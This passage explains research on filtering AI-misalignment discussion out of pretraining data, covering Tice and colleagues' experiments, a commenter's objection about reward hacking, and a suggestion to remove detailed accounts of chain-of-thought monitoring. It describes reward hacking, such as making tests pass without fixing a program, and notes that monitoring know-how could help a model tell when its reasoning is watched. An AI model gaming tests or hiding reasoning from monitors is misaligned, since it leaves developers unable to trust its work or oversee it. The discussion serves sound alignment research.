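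This evidence comes from small models choosing between two written options. Tice and colleagues trained each kind of model from scratch only once, and didn't put any of them through reinforcement learning on hard tasks. Pachocki thinks alignment acquired from early training data holds up poorly under that kind of training. A model that usually has well-meaning thoughts may learn to bend them as needed to reach a difficult goal.

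### Meeting reward hacking without warning

A commenter in an online discussion expected filtering out AI discourse to make models more aligned at first but cause other problems later. The main example was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by a method the developers didn't intend, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. A model that has never read about reward hacking will probably do it less often. But when it does discover such a trick and is rewarded, it has no context for what it has done. The commenter thought the model would then be more likely to become misaligned in general and less likely to correct itself.

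How often a model cheats may matter less than it seems over a long training run. Suppose an unfiltered model tries a particular trick in 1 per cent of attempts, and filtering cuts this to 0.1 per cent. The chance that the filtered model tries it at least once in 10,000 attempts is still

$$1 - 0.999^{10000} > 0.9999.$$

Both models will almost certainly find the trick, and training can then make either model use it more often. After that, the important difference is in what each model learns from being rewarded for the trick, and the commenter expected the filtered model to do worse in this respect.

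Some of Tice and colleagues' results fit this objection. After both models were trained as assistants, the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Their documents about well-behaved AIs also often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it, so the most successful model was also trained on plenty of text about misbehaviour. But nobody gave the filtered model a chance to cheat in reinforcement learning and then checked how it generalized, so the objection remains a plausible guess.

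One of the researchers replied that the team didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. The researcher mainly worried that filtering would make models understand AI much less well, and so make them worse at alignment research and at advising policymakers and the public about the risks.

Tice and colleagues instead suggest adding good examples, putting existing discussion of misalignment into context, and filtering selectively. They say that detailed discussion of how developers monitor chains of thought might still be worth removing, because it could help a model infer when somebody is reading its reasoning. A model trained this way would know what reward hacking is and why developers object to it, but would know less about how they look for it.
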